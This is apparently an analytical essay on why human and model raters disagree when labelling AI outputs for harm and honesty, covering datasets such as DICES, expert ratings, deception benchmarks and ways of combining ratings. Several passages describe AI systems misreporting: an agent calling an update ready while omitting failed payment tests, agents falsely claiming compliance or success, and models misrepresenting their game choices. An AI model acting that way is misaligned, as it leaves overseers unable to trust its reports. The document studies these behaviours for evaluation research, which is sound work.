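*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two collections, DICES-350 and the larger DICES-990, drawn from the same pool of conversations meant to provoke a chatbot.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123 | 173 |
| Raters later removed | 19 | 13 |
| Ratings per conversation | 123 (104 after removals) | 60–70 |
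| Countries | US | US and India |
| Who rated what | Everyone rated everything | Each person rated a subset |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |

The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. A "yes" to any question makes the rating "unsafe", so a rater who noticed an endorsement counts the same as one who thought the reply could get someone hurt. Of the 36,400 ratings left in DICES-350, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

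Groups of raters can differ a lot over a particular conversation. In one, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters. With only 23 Black and 25 White raters, the 34-point gap has a 95% interval of about 7 to 60 points. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so gaps this large are probably not typical.

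### Single traits and combinations

To look for general patterns, Homan and colleagues pooled both collections and fitted a Bayesian multilevel model with terms for ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. They list the effects as odds ratios, but their model is a probit, and exponentiating a probit coefficient doesn't give an odds ratio. The table below converts the main results back to the latent scale, on which the residual has a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows how each difference would change a 10% chance of an "unsafe" rating.

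| Comparison | Difference (95% interval) | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian rather than White | +1.12 (0.78 to 1.48) | 44% |
| Indigenous rather than White | +0.82 (0.21 to 1.44) | 32% |
| Latine rather than White | +0.25 (−0.12 to 0.62) | 15% |
| Black rather than White | +0.13 (−0.24 to 0.53) | 13% |
| East Asian rather than White | −0.64 (−1.01 to −0.27) | 3% |
| Woman rather than man | +0.22 (−0.02 to 0.46) | 14% |

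The South Asian result may partly reflect where raters live, because DICES-990 drew more than half of its raters from India and the model has no term for country. The Indigenous result comes from ten raters. Older raters reported less harm than younger ones, with a gap of about 0.57 between the oldest and youngest groups if the software used its default coding for ordered categories. (The paper's text gives the opposite direction at one point, but its coefficients, figures and discussion all show older raters reporting less.) Average differences between groups are a poor guide to individual items. For example, raters from Generation X and older were more likely than Generation Z raters to call the lynching conversation unsafe, by 67% to 55%.

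Homan and colleagues emphasize combinations of traits most. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more harm than men, while among East Asian raters women reported less. They also state that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but this figure uses only the interaction term. Adding the model's terms for being East Asian and for being a woman puts East Asian women 0.66 below White men in the first phase of data collection and about level with them in the third (DICES-350). Including combinations barely improved the model's predictions, so these differences are better treated as leads for a larger study than as established effects.

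A rater's background may also affect how strongly they react to worse content. Experts had graded some of the conversations for degree of harm. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call one of these unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, though only ten Indigenous people took part. For White raters, the chance rose by 11 percentage points.

### Differences within a group

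Group averages can differ even though most of the disagreement is between members of the same group. If demographic traits explained most of the variation in rater severity, accounting for them would greatly reduce its estimated standard deviation, but there is no sign of a large fall. The estimate was 0.85 with no demographic terms, 0.90 with the traits added separately and 0.81 with combinations of traits. The 0.85 isn't strictly comparable with the other two because that model probably included 44 people who had not stated their ethnicity.

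Severity has a standard deviation of 0.90 among raters who share every recorded trait, so two such raters typically differ by about 1.0 on the latent scale. That is more than four times the average gap between women and men, and close to the largest gap between any group and White raters. Overall severity accounts for roughly 28% of the latent variance in the model without demographics, compared with 6% in the Appen study of AI responses. Ethnicity, gender, age and education leave most of this variation in severity unexplained.

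The paper's marginal R² of 0.28 measures how much of the variance the fixed terms explain. Those terms include the phase of data collection as well as demographics, so the 0.28 can't be attributed to demographics alone.

The pattern is similar for images. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) asked 637 people to rate 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group gives a higher score than a rater from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

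| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, even the age difference, which is too small to matter. If the scores were roughly normal, a probability of 0.57 would mean that race accounts for about 1.5% of the variance in Black and White raters' scores, and 0.55 would mean that gender accounts for less than 1%.

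The gap between Black and White raters was less than half as large when the question asked about harm to others rather than harm to themselves. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, give mean scores on a scale from 0 to 4, from what appears to be the same data. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77 for harm to themselves, compared with 1.35 and 1.15 for harm to others. If an evaluator asks only "is this harmful?", each rater has to decide which kind of harm to rate.

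Rastogi and colleagues measured how cohesive each group of raters was by dividing the agreement within the group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole and 1.39 for Black raters from Generation Z, the highest of any group. But overall reliability was only 0.24. If Black Generation Z raters agree with outsiders at about that level, their agreement with one another is about 0.33, which is still low. The researchers also favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about, so ordinary images would probably produce less disagreement.

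### How groups use the scale

Two groups with the same average rating may still use the scale differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) measure responsiveness, which is how well a group's scores follow the severity of the content. Severity can't be observed, so they compare the scores with a reference, such as the "safe" and "unsafe" labels of trained raters.

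One measure tests whether images that a group scores higher are more likely to be unsafe, as judged by the trained raters. Suppose the trained raters judge as unsafe 20% of the images that a group scores 1, 40% of those it scores 2 and 40% of those it scores 3. Only the step from 1 to 2 is informative. The measure increases with each rise in this percentage above the highest level reached at lower scores, and decreases with each fall. A second measure tests whether unsafe images get higher scores than safe ones overall. A group can do well on the second and badly on the first if it separates mild from severe content but uses the middle of the scale inconsistently.

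Mishra and colleagues applied both measures to the image ratings of Rastogi and colleagues, so their results aren't independent evidence that groups differ. With the trained raters as the reference, groups of Latine and East Asian raters did worst on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. When the researchers used the rest of the crowd as the reference instead, groups of Black raters did worst on both measures, even though the ratings were the same. A low score therefore shows that a group departs from the chosen standard, which may or may not be a fault. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

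The same kind of pattern appeared in a set of 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. When the crowd's ratings were used as the reference for severity, the scores of raters who considered religion important followed severity less closely than other raters' scores did. Few AI evaluations record raters' religion, though it may predict ratings better than the traits they do record.

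### Whether expertise removes disagreement

Experts can also disagree when they rate AI outputs. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had similar training, a shared rubric and a joint calibration session, yet their reliability was poor on all eight criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. It was 0.20 even for correctness, which the rubric defined as conformity with clinical evidence.

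Much of the disagreement was systematic. The three psychiatrists' average scores across all criteria were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. The first scored a response higher than the third in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The widest gap was on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. The first psychiatrist averaged 3.82 on this criterion, while the third gave 92% of responses a 2 and averaged 2.13.

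In interviews, each psychiatrist described a different priority. The first focused on whether a response could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. The third looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that all three are legitimate clinical philosophies and that an average of the three represents none of them.

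That reading fits the dispute about the AI's limits, but the evidence for it is weaker elsewhere. In the paper's methods section, 5 is the best score on every criterion, but in the results section a high harm score means more harm. The third psychiatrist's average scores were above 4.7 on both harm criteria. If 5 meant most harmful, this psychiatrist saw nearly every response as dangerous, which is how the researchers interpret the scores. If 5 meant best, the same psychiatrist was the strictest on quality but the most lenient on harm, and the explanation that this person was demanding across the board needs revising.

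The low correlations also make the scores look further apart than they were, because the responses were fairly similar and there was little variance between items. The average deviation was about half a point. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 would give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 would give 0.67. Disagreement was greatest where mistakes could do the most harm, at about 0.60 for responses about hallucinations and suicide, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder.

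Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help. They argue that prolonged calibration may produce conformity instead of independent judgement, and that where no correct answer exists, adjudication only makes one expert give way. Their argument goes too far for the criterion with the worst agreement. An evaluator could replace that criterion with two factual questions, asking whether the response states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both. Whether a response must do one or both is a policy decision, which someone could then make openly instead of leaving it hidden in the scores.

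Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't show how often experts disagree, but their ratings show that qualifications and a calibration session don't guarantee agreement. Experts as a group may also differ from other people, in a direction that is hard to predict. In DICES-350, trust and safety experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the crowd's majority called safe, while the reverse happened for 4%. In the 2024 analysis of the image data, by contrast, Rastogi and colleagues found that for 25% of the images, most trained raters chose safe and the diverse raters chose unsafe. The two groups disagreed mainly about bias. The 25% is partly due to the selection of images, because the researchers prioritized those that the original submitter had called unsafe and most of the trained raters had called safe.

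### Telling carelessness from a sincere difference

Disagreement among raters deserves attention only if it is sincere. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and unclear items. Several checks help, but each misses some cases.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat items, shown again after a delay | Random answers, slips, changing moods | People who always give the same answer; a steady misreading of the rubric |
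| Attention checks with an instructed answer | People who don't read the text | People who read but don't think; tiredness later in the session |
| Reading time | Answers given faster than anyone could read | Idle time that looks like care; fast readers who look careless |
| Consistency across related items | Scores unrelated to the content | Careful people who see a distinction the evaluator missed |
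| Written reasons | Misreadings, and principles behind unusual scores | Reasons invented afterwards; silence from most raters |

Repeat items should be spread through the work, far enough apart that the rater forgets them. They are the most direct test of random error, but a rater who marks everything harmless without reading will match their earlier ratings every time. Jafari and colleagues collected no repeat ratings, so they can't measure how much of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from inconsistency. Inconsistency can't explain the third psychiatrist's nearly uniform scores for clarity about the AI's limits, but it could explain some of the disagreement on other criteria.

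An attention check should have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the rater's values. For example, the text can tell raters to choose "unsure". If researchers instead use a joke as a check because they assume every reasonable person will call it harmful, they will remove people for their opinions.

Aroyo and colleagues counted how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the overall median time of 120 seconds per conversation. A rater who often takes under 30 seconds to read a conversation and answer 16 questions is probably not reading closely. A single fast response is weak evidence of this, since some conversations are short and plainly harmless.

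Consistency across items is useful because it doesn't require raters to agree on what counts as harmful. Strict and lenient raters should both find extreme content worse than benign content, and most of the DICES raters who passed screening did. In Homan and colleagues' model, greater severity had an average effect of 0.47 on the latent scale, with a standard deviation across people of only 0.16. Almost everyone therefore rated more severe content as more harmful, which makes careless clicking an unlikely explanation for the large differences in how strict raters were overall.

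Written reasons can show that raters are answering different questions. In the image study, White women's comments often mentioned harm to others, which suggests that some of them were reporting more than their own reaction. But raters left comments on only 8.4% of ratings, and the researchers used a language model to summarise the comments for a few selected groups. Asking every rater for a short reason on a small random set of items would give a fairer sample. Interviews give more detail and can show that scores that look careless follow a considered standard, as the third psychiatrist's did.

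Screening out raters for disagreeing with others, as Homan and colleagues partly did, is the riskiest approach because it assumes the conclusion. Any screening can also change the makeup of the pool. Judging by the published counts for DICES-350, screening removed 14 of 61 men, 5 of 62 women and none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may have been less careful, but an evaluator who balances a pool by gender should check that it is still balanced after screening.

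### Error, information or a choice of judge

Some evaluators treat the disagreement that survives these checks as error to remove. Their best argument is that many evaluations test whether a response breaks a stated rule, and a rule is useless if its meaning changes with the reader. Developers need a standard that stays the same from one model to the next, and users need to know what it is. Mishra and colleagues describe trained raters as people who apply guidelines instead of expressing a preference. The usual objection is that agreement among raters can hide what the people who wrote the guidelines overlooked. Supporters can answer that the remedy is to improve the rule rather than have raters vote on every response. This answer is persuasive when the rule can be made precise, but less so when it contains a word like "offensive".

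Others want to keep disagreement as information. A response that 59% of people call unsafe is different from one that everyone calls unsafe, and a single label erases the difference. Jafari and colleagues propose using disagreement as a signal for human review, since their experts differed most on suicide and psychosis. But a record of ratings preserves raters' mistakes along with their convictions. Even with that record, a developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and a chatbot still has to give the user one answer.

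On another view, disagreement raises the question of whose judgement the evaluation should represent. Every harm rate already represents somebody's judgement, and if the raters are whoever a contractor had available, their views become the standard without anyone having chosen them. Jafari and colleagues call aggregation a policy choice for this reason, and point out that patients, carers and community health workers have had no say in a standard set by psychiatrists. The strongest objection is that harm isn't always a matter of opinion. Whether a dose of medicine is dangerous doesn't depend on how many people think it is, and a representative majority may overlook harm to a small minority.

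That objection limits who should judge a given question, but someone still has to decide whose judgement counts, for example by choosing pharmacologists to judge doses or the targets of a slur to judge its effect. That decision has to come first, because nobody can call a rating an error without a standard to compare it with, or know which disagreements to preserve without knowing whose views matter.

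### Defining a target population and reweighting to it

The target population is the set of people whose judgement the result is meant to describe. It might be all adults in a country, the users of a product, the people its outputs affect, or qualified members of a profession. The evaluator should write down the target population before recruiting raters, because after seeing the ratings it is too easy to choose the population whose answers one prefers.

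The raters need not match the target exactly. DICES-350 and the image study deliberately recruited similar numbers from each group, which makes it easier to compare groups but means that their overall averages don't describe any real population. Reweighting corrects for this. If $W_g$ is the share of group *g* in the target population and $\hat{p}_g$ is the share of that group's raters who call a response harmful, the estimate for the population is

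$$\hat{p} = \sum_g W_g\,\hat{p}_g$$

Suppose the target for the lynching conversation is a population that is 60% White and 12% Black, broadly like the United States.

| Group | Raters | Called it unsafe | Share of raters | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Black | 23 | 70% | 22% | 12% |
| Everyone else | 56 | 64% | 54% | 28% |

Fifty-nine percent of the raters called the conversation unsafe. Reweighting gives 0.60 × 36% + 0.12 × 70% + 0.28 × 64% = 48%, which reverses the majority. If the target population is instead the people whom lynching historically threatened, the figure is 70%. Each figure describes the judgment of a different group, so none is a corrected version of the others.

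Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Each White rater counts about two and a half times as much as in the plain average, so the 104 raters give only about as much precision as 61 equally weighted ones. The 95% interval around 48% runs from about 36% to 60%, which is too wide to show which side has the majority.

Reweighting usually matters less for averages over many items, because the gaps between groups are smaller. Weighting the image ratings to the same target, with the remaining 28% split equally among the other three ethnicities, lowers the mean harm to the rater from 0.96 to 0.87 on the scale from 0 to 4. An evaluator can quickly check the effect of reweighting by reporting the result with and without weights.

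Weighting assumes that the raters in each group resemble the rest of that group. Crowd workers may differ from other people of the same age and ethnicity, and weights based on those traits don't correct for that. The best traits for weighting predict ratings and have a known distribution in the target population, so religion or country may be better choices than gender. Very small groups should be combined with others or enlarged by recruiting more raters, since otherwise one person's opinion can represent millions of people. If nobody from a group took part, as with patients in the psychiatric study, weighting can't add that group's views.

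## Why honesty is hard to label consistently

Raters can usually judge harm from the response alone, but honesty also depends on what was true and what the model had been told, and the rater may see neither. "Honest" can also mean several things, so two raters who read a transcript with equal care may give it opposite labels.

### Four questions behind one label

A rater deciding whether an AI system was honest may be asking about any of the following:

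- **Falsity:** is the statement untrue?
- **Knowledge:** did the model have information that contradicts it?
- **Intent:** did the model make the statement in order to mislead someone?
- **Omission:** does the response leave out something the reader needed to know?

The answers can differ when graders ask whether a response is false, whether the model had information to the contrary, and whether it was trying to fool the user. A model trained before an election may name the wrong president without having any information to the contrary. A model that writes dialogue for a lying character produces a known falsehood without trying to fool the user. A response can also mislead without containing a single false statement.

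Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to check whether a software update is ready for release. The agent runs all 40 tests, and its log shows that 37 pass and three fail. All three failures are in the code that takes payments. The agent then reports: "I ran the full test suite. The core tests pass and the update is ready for release." No project file defines which tests are core.

Rater D checks the report for false statements. The agent did run the full suite, "core" could exclude payments, and readiness is partly a matter of opinion, so D labels the report honest. Rater E thinks about the manager, who would want to know that customers may be unable to pay, and labels it dishonest. Neither has misread anything, so adding raters would only show how many people interpret the task each way.

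| Question | Answer for this report | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Unclear | A project file that lists the payment tests as core |
| Knowledge | The agent had the test results, but they contradict the report only if payments are core | A fault that cut off the results before they reached the agent |
| Intent | Unknown | Written reasoning in which the agent plans to hide the failures |
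| Omission | Yes | An earlier message that told the manager about the failures |

Researchers deal with this by choosing one question and defining it narrowly, but they choose different questions. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, studied AI agents that tried to get another agent to approve requests it had grounds to reject. They define a false claim as a statement that the scenario's documents contradict, whether it concerns the world or the agent's own abilities and access. The release report contains no false claim by that definition. To check separately whether the agent knowingly said something false, they ask it after each run whether it said anything it believed to be false, though an agent that has just lied may lie again.

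Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, define deception without reference to intent. They count a statement as deceptive if it contradicts information available to the model and if a listener who believed it would act in a way that serves the model's instructions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, study strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so they have to consider intent. The same transcript could be deceptive under one definition but not the other.

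### When the label comes with the test

Some benchmarks label honesty without a human judging each transcript. They give a model a fact, ask about it, and count the answer as dishonest if it contradicts the fact. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss an example from MASK, a benchmark that measures how readily models lie. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows about a recent incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure.

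Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which MASK's rules would label dishonest. But the reply also describes the agent snapping to attention and locking eyes with the President. The full reply looks like a scene written at the user's request, and writing a character who lies is not lying. When asked directly, several Google models mostly rated such prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. This evidence is only suggestive, because the question itself draws attention to the possibility that a scenario is artificial.

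Built-in labels can go wrong in other ways. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. A test that compared this with Gemini's usual answer would record a lie, but they think the prompt had changed what the model treated as true. In another test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then announced that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong answer would count as deception, although the model had openly explained it. (The dataset's creators have since revised it.)

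These are selected cases, and the paper doesn't estimate how often built-in labels fail. MASK was also designed to measure a model's overall tendency to lie, which may still be measured well enough if some individual transcripts are mislabeled. But the cases do show that a perfectly repeatable label can measure the wrong thing. A human who reads the whole transcript can spot the role-play, but then has to decide whether it counts as dishonesty, and raters may disagree about that too.

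### How much the rater has to infer

Agreement was highest in a study where raters had very little to infer. Taylor and Bergen had 18 language models play simple games in which each player chooses A or B. In the main game, one player can win only at the other's expense. The model chose A or B, then sent the other player a message in its own words, such as a claim to have chosen B.

A human labelled each of the 12,960 messages as announcing action A, announcing action B, or unclear. This rater saw one message at a time and knew nothing about the game it came from. GPT-4o mini labelled the same messages and disagreed with the human on 846, giving a kappa of 0.90. These figures imply a chance agreement of only about 36%, so a very common category did not lower kappa. A second human then labelled the disputed messages and agreed with the first on 611 of them (72%). No two people labelled the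 full set, so the kappa of 0.90 measures agreement between a person and a model.

The researchers decided afterwards whether a player had been deceptive. They compared the announced action with the recorded one and checked whether the rules of the game rewarded misleading the other player. Neither the human nor GPT-4o mini had to make that judgment.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, asked for more interpretation. They study sycophancy, which they define as the extent to which a model's support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent view. One group of crowd workers read a model's reply and judged how strongly it supported a claim, as a probability. A second group judged how strongly the user's prompt implied belief in it. The workers' ratings served to check the language models that do this grading in the benchmark itself. Sycophancy is then a slope, estimated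 separately for each claim:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(v) + \epsilon$$

Here *c* is the support in the reply, *v* is the belief in the prompt, and the logit function converts a probability to log-odds. If β is 0.2, the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. Graders don't have to decide whether any single reply is sycophantic.

Individual human ratings of replies had a correlation of 0.54 with the automated score. Taking the median of each item's ratings, with at least four per item, raised it to 0.77. For prompts, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.83. Taking the median partly cancels individual raters' errors, so the size of the rise gives a rough idea of how well the raters agreed with one another. If their errors were independent and medians behave like means, two people's ratings of the same reply had a correlation of only about 0.35,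 compared with more than 0.7 for prompts. Botas and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference: the prompts were written to express one of three attitudes, and the replies took much longer to read.

The median item in the reply task had 340 words, which takes about 82 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, but the median rater spent 49 seconds. Seventy-one per cent of the ratings were faster than the estimated reading time, and only 45% passed both attention checks. The correlations use the 673 of 1,883 ratings left after removing ratings that failed the checks, ratings marked as not understood, and items with too few remaining ratings.

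Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from skimming rather than from different interpretations. A median can't correct errors that most raters share. This is a particular problem for honesty, because one late sentence can make a response honest, and most people who skim will miss it. Also, the 0.77 measures agreement with a language model's score, which may be wrong in the same places.

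### Five raters and 28 cases

Raters can also disagree widely about questions that concern only the visible text. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had the language model GLM-5.2 play a text adventure and declare its quest complete, unreachable or incomplete. When the model claimed more than it had earned, its last messages sometimes presented the journey as meaningful, as a substitute for the success it lacked. Raters looked for three markers of this: language about meaning, talk of a legacy, and acknowledgement of sacrifice. Bronder's own coding rules were to go by the text and ignore whether it seemed sincere.

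Two people and three language models judged the same 28 cases. The table compares each of them with Bronder. His figure of 21 and the kappas for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra can be calculated from the published counts.

| Rater | "Yes" out of 28 | Same answer as Bronder | Cohen's kappa with Bronder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronder | 21 | | |
| Second human, a game designer | 26 | 19 | −0.13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 18 | 19 | 0.25 |
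| GPT-5.6 chat model | 17 | 24 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | 20 | 0.41 |

All five graders said "yes" to only nine of the 28 cases. The second human and GLM-5.2 agreed with Bronder equally often, but their kappas differ widely because the human said "yes" almost every time. The sample made this worse, since an earlier screening had flagged all 28 cases as likely positives, leaving few clear negatives to agree on. The two humans agreed on 14 of the 16 cases that the screening had flagged with confidence, and on 5 of the 12 borderline ones.

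Bronder then gave the second human, a game designer, clearer rules and asked for new judgements on the nine disputed cases. The designer took 2.6 times as long per case but changed only two of the seven "yes" answers that Bronder had rejected, and one of the two "no" answers. Bronder concludes that a rater's strictness depends on disposition, not instructions. Nine cases and one rater can't establish that, especially as the rater had already committed to an answer. Bronder also discloses that an AI system carried out the analyses and wrote much of the text. Still, the exercise gives a reason to doubt that telling raters to "just code what the text says" will make them agree. It's usually plain whether a message announces action A, but raters can differ over how much a message must say before it "acknowledges sacrifice".

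### When the rater can't see what happened

Raters may also lack the facts they need. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied AI systems that were told to follow a procedure, such as opening 50 files one at a time. A system might agree and then process all the files in one batch, which would be obvious from the log of its actions but not necessarily from its report.

Nine people who saw only the text classified 29 pairs of sessions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 sessions in which the system had complied. Guessing would probably have got a few right, so the raters seem to have shared a mistaken expectation as well as lacked information. Six language models that read the same text averaged 40% to 53% accuracy, and reached 60% at best. A rater who called every session compliant would have scored 52%.

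Shin argues mathematically that no reader, human or machine, could ever detect the gap from text alone. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a reader can't learn more about the system's actions than the text contains. The text may still contain useful evidence, however. For example, an incorrect description of a file may be a sign that the system never opened it.

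| Study | Who judged | Items | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Bergen | One human and one language model | 12,960 messages | Which action does the message announce? | Kappa 0.90 |
| Botas and colleagues, replies | 99 crowd workers, compared with an automated score | 147 of 200 items | How strongly does the reply support the claim? | Correlation 0.54 (single ratings), 0.77 (medians) |
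| Botas and colleagues, prompts | 168 crowd workers, compared with an automated score | 114 of 200 items | How strongly does the user seem to believe the claim? | Correlation 0.76, 0.83 |
| Botas and colleagues, screening | Two language models | 11,172 prompts before filtering | Does the prompt add new evidence? | 98.4% agreement, kappa 0.28 |
| Bronder | Two humans | 28 cases | Is a particular marker present? | 68% agreement, kappa −0.13 |
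| Shin | Nine humans | 29 pairs of sessions | Did the system follow the procedure? | Fleiss' kappa 0.13 |

The results fit the idea that agreement falls as raters have to infer more, but they can't prove it. A correlation, unlike kappa, ignores a constant difference in strictness between raters. Bronder's kappa comes from cases chosen because they looked positive, and the 0.28 for screening is low mainly because the two models flagged only 0.6% and 1.5% of prompts. The studies also differ in their raters, number of categories and text length. A fair test would give the same transcripts to similar groups of raters and change only the question.

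### Splitting the question

As with the psychiatrists' criterion about the AI's limits, an evaluator can replace "was this honest?" with smaller questions that have checkable answers. For the release report, these might be:

1. What does the report claim about the tests?
2. Does the log contradict any of those claims?
3. Did the agent receive the results that showed the failures?
4. Does the report mention the failures?

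D and E would probably agree on nearly all of this. They still disagree about whether leaving out a serious failure counts as dishonest, and the evaluator can settle that with a written rule that applies to every item.

The main evidence for this approach is Taylor and Bergen's kappa of 0.90. This evidence is indirect because they did not ask a comparable group to label the same messages as deceptive or honest, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Bronder's markers suggest that a narrower question isn't necessarily clearer.

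Splitting the label can also miss some cases. Taylor and Bergen count a misrepresentation only when the message explicitly announces an action, so they never catch a model that misleads by being vague. In one of their games, which rewards cooperation, the models announced the cooperative choice but took the safe one 244 times, and did the reverse 66 times. Sorting the messages establishes that they were false, but whether this was deception or self-protection depends on how deception is defined.

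### Showing raters what the model knew

Raters can't tell whether a model knew its statement was false without seeing the model's instructions, the documents it received and the results of its actions. In Bronder's game, every declaration that the quest was complete was false, because real success ended the game automatically. But the model didn't know this at first. After Bronder added one sentence explaining how to win, false declarations fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. Many fewer games reached a declaration at all (10 instead of 43), so the effect is hard to measure exactly. The drop still suggests that some of the earlier false declarations were mistakes by a model that lacked information, and a rater who hadn't seen the instructions could easily have called them lies.

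Shin's results also suggest that evidence matters, since automatic scoring from the action logs agreed with a human reference at a kappa above 0.80. That supports using logs to establish what a system did, but it doesn't show that people who see the logs will agree about honesty. A tenth rater had information about the system's actions, but Shin left that person out of the main result, and one informed rater couldn't have shown whether informed raters agree with each other.

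Evidence of what a model knew is limited. A document in the model's input shows that the information was available, but not that the model used it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that a model's written reasoning is usually clear evidence when it states a plan to deceive. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Records can also be wrong. In one of Bronder's games, the model wrote "But I do not halt yet", but the software recorded a final declaration of success with 75% confidence. Of 256 recorded declarations, 11 were doubtful in this way.

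The order in which raters see the evidence may matter too. A rater who already knows that the model chose A may be more likely to read an ambiguous message as a claim to have chosen B. Taylor and Bergen avoided this by showing the rater only the message. If the same person has to interpret the message and check the log, they can record what the message claims before they see the log.

### Allowing "cannot tell"

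Raters who must choose between "honest" and "dishonest" have to guess when the transcript doesn't contain the answer, and their guesses will reflect how suspicious they are. There is little evidence that letting them answer "cannot tell" works, though it seems an obvious improvement. Taylor and Bergen's scheme included a category for unclear messages and had high agreement, but they didn't test the scheme without that category. Bronder's second human could answer "cannot decide" and never did, despite spending a median of only 30 seconds on each case.

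The model playing Bronder's game often used a similar option. At first its only options were to declare the quest complete or unreachable, and it did so in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder added "incomplete", the model chose that in 28 of 40 games and made a definite claim in only seven. The two sets of games ran at different times, so other changes may have contributed, and the model may have chosen "incomplete" because that answer could never be marked wrong. The result shows that the available answers can greatly change how honest a model looks, but not that human raters would use such an option well.

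Separating two reasons for not answering would help. A rater who answers "The transcript doesn't show this" needs more evidence, while "I have the evidence and am undecided" suggests a borderline case or an unclear rule. The evaluator also has to report these answers. If raters call 10 of 100 responses deceptive and 60 honest, and can't tell for 30, the rate of deception is 14% among the responses they could judge, but could be anywhere from 10% to 40% overall.

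### Testing for intent

Intent is the hardest of the four questions to answer from a single transcript, but an evaluator can sometimes investigate it by changing the situation. Taylor and Bergen compared games in which the model sent its message before the other player moved with games in which it sent the message afterwards, when a lie could no longer affect the result. Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly more often when they sent the message first, a difference that graders could not have found by rating messages one at a time.

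Such a comparison describes a model's general behaviour and can't prove that any particular message was an attempt to mislead. Taylor and Bergen don't claim that the models have intentions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also recommend varying the scenario, to distinguish a fixed reaction from behaviour that depends on what the other party believes. For the release report, the evaluator could run the agent again with one manager who asks for a list of every failed test and another who is impatient to release. If the agent mentions the payment failures to the first manager but regularly hides them from the second, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation.

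## Combining several ratings into one label

Response 2 received harm ratings of 2, 2 and 5 from raters A, B and C. Whether it counts towards the harm rate depends on how the evaluator combines the three ratings. The next table applies seven rules for combining ratings to the small table of ratings. If a rule produces a score, a score of 3 or more means harmful.

| Rule | Response 1 (1, 2, 3) | Response 2 (2, 2, 5) | Response 3 (3, 4, 5) | Response 4 (2, 4, 3) | Harm rate |
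|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters give 3 or more | No | No | Yes | No | 25% |
| Most raters give 3 or more | No | No | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| Any rater gives a 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Median after removing severity | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Any rater gives 3 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The same twelve ratings give harm rates from 25% to 100%. Each rule makes assumptions about the raters and throws some information away.

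| Rule | What it assumes | What it discards | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Raters are usually right about harmful items and about harmless ones, and err independently | Minority ratings, and how close the vote was | Clear categories; misses and false alarms equally costly |
| Mean | The steps on the scale are equal | The spread (3, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 5 look the same) | Comparing models' average scores |
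| Median | Only the order of the ratings matters | Extreme ratings, including correct warnings | Ordered scales and a few careless raters |
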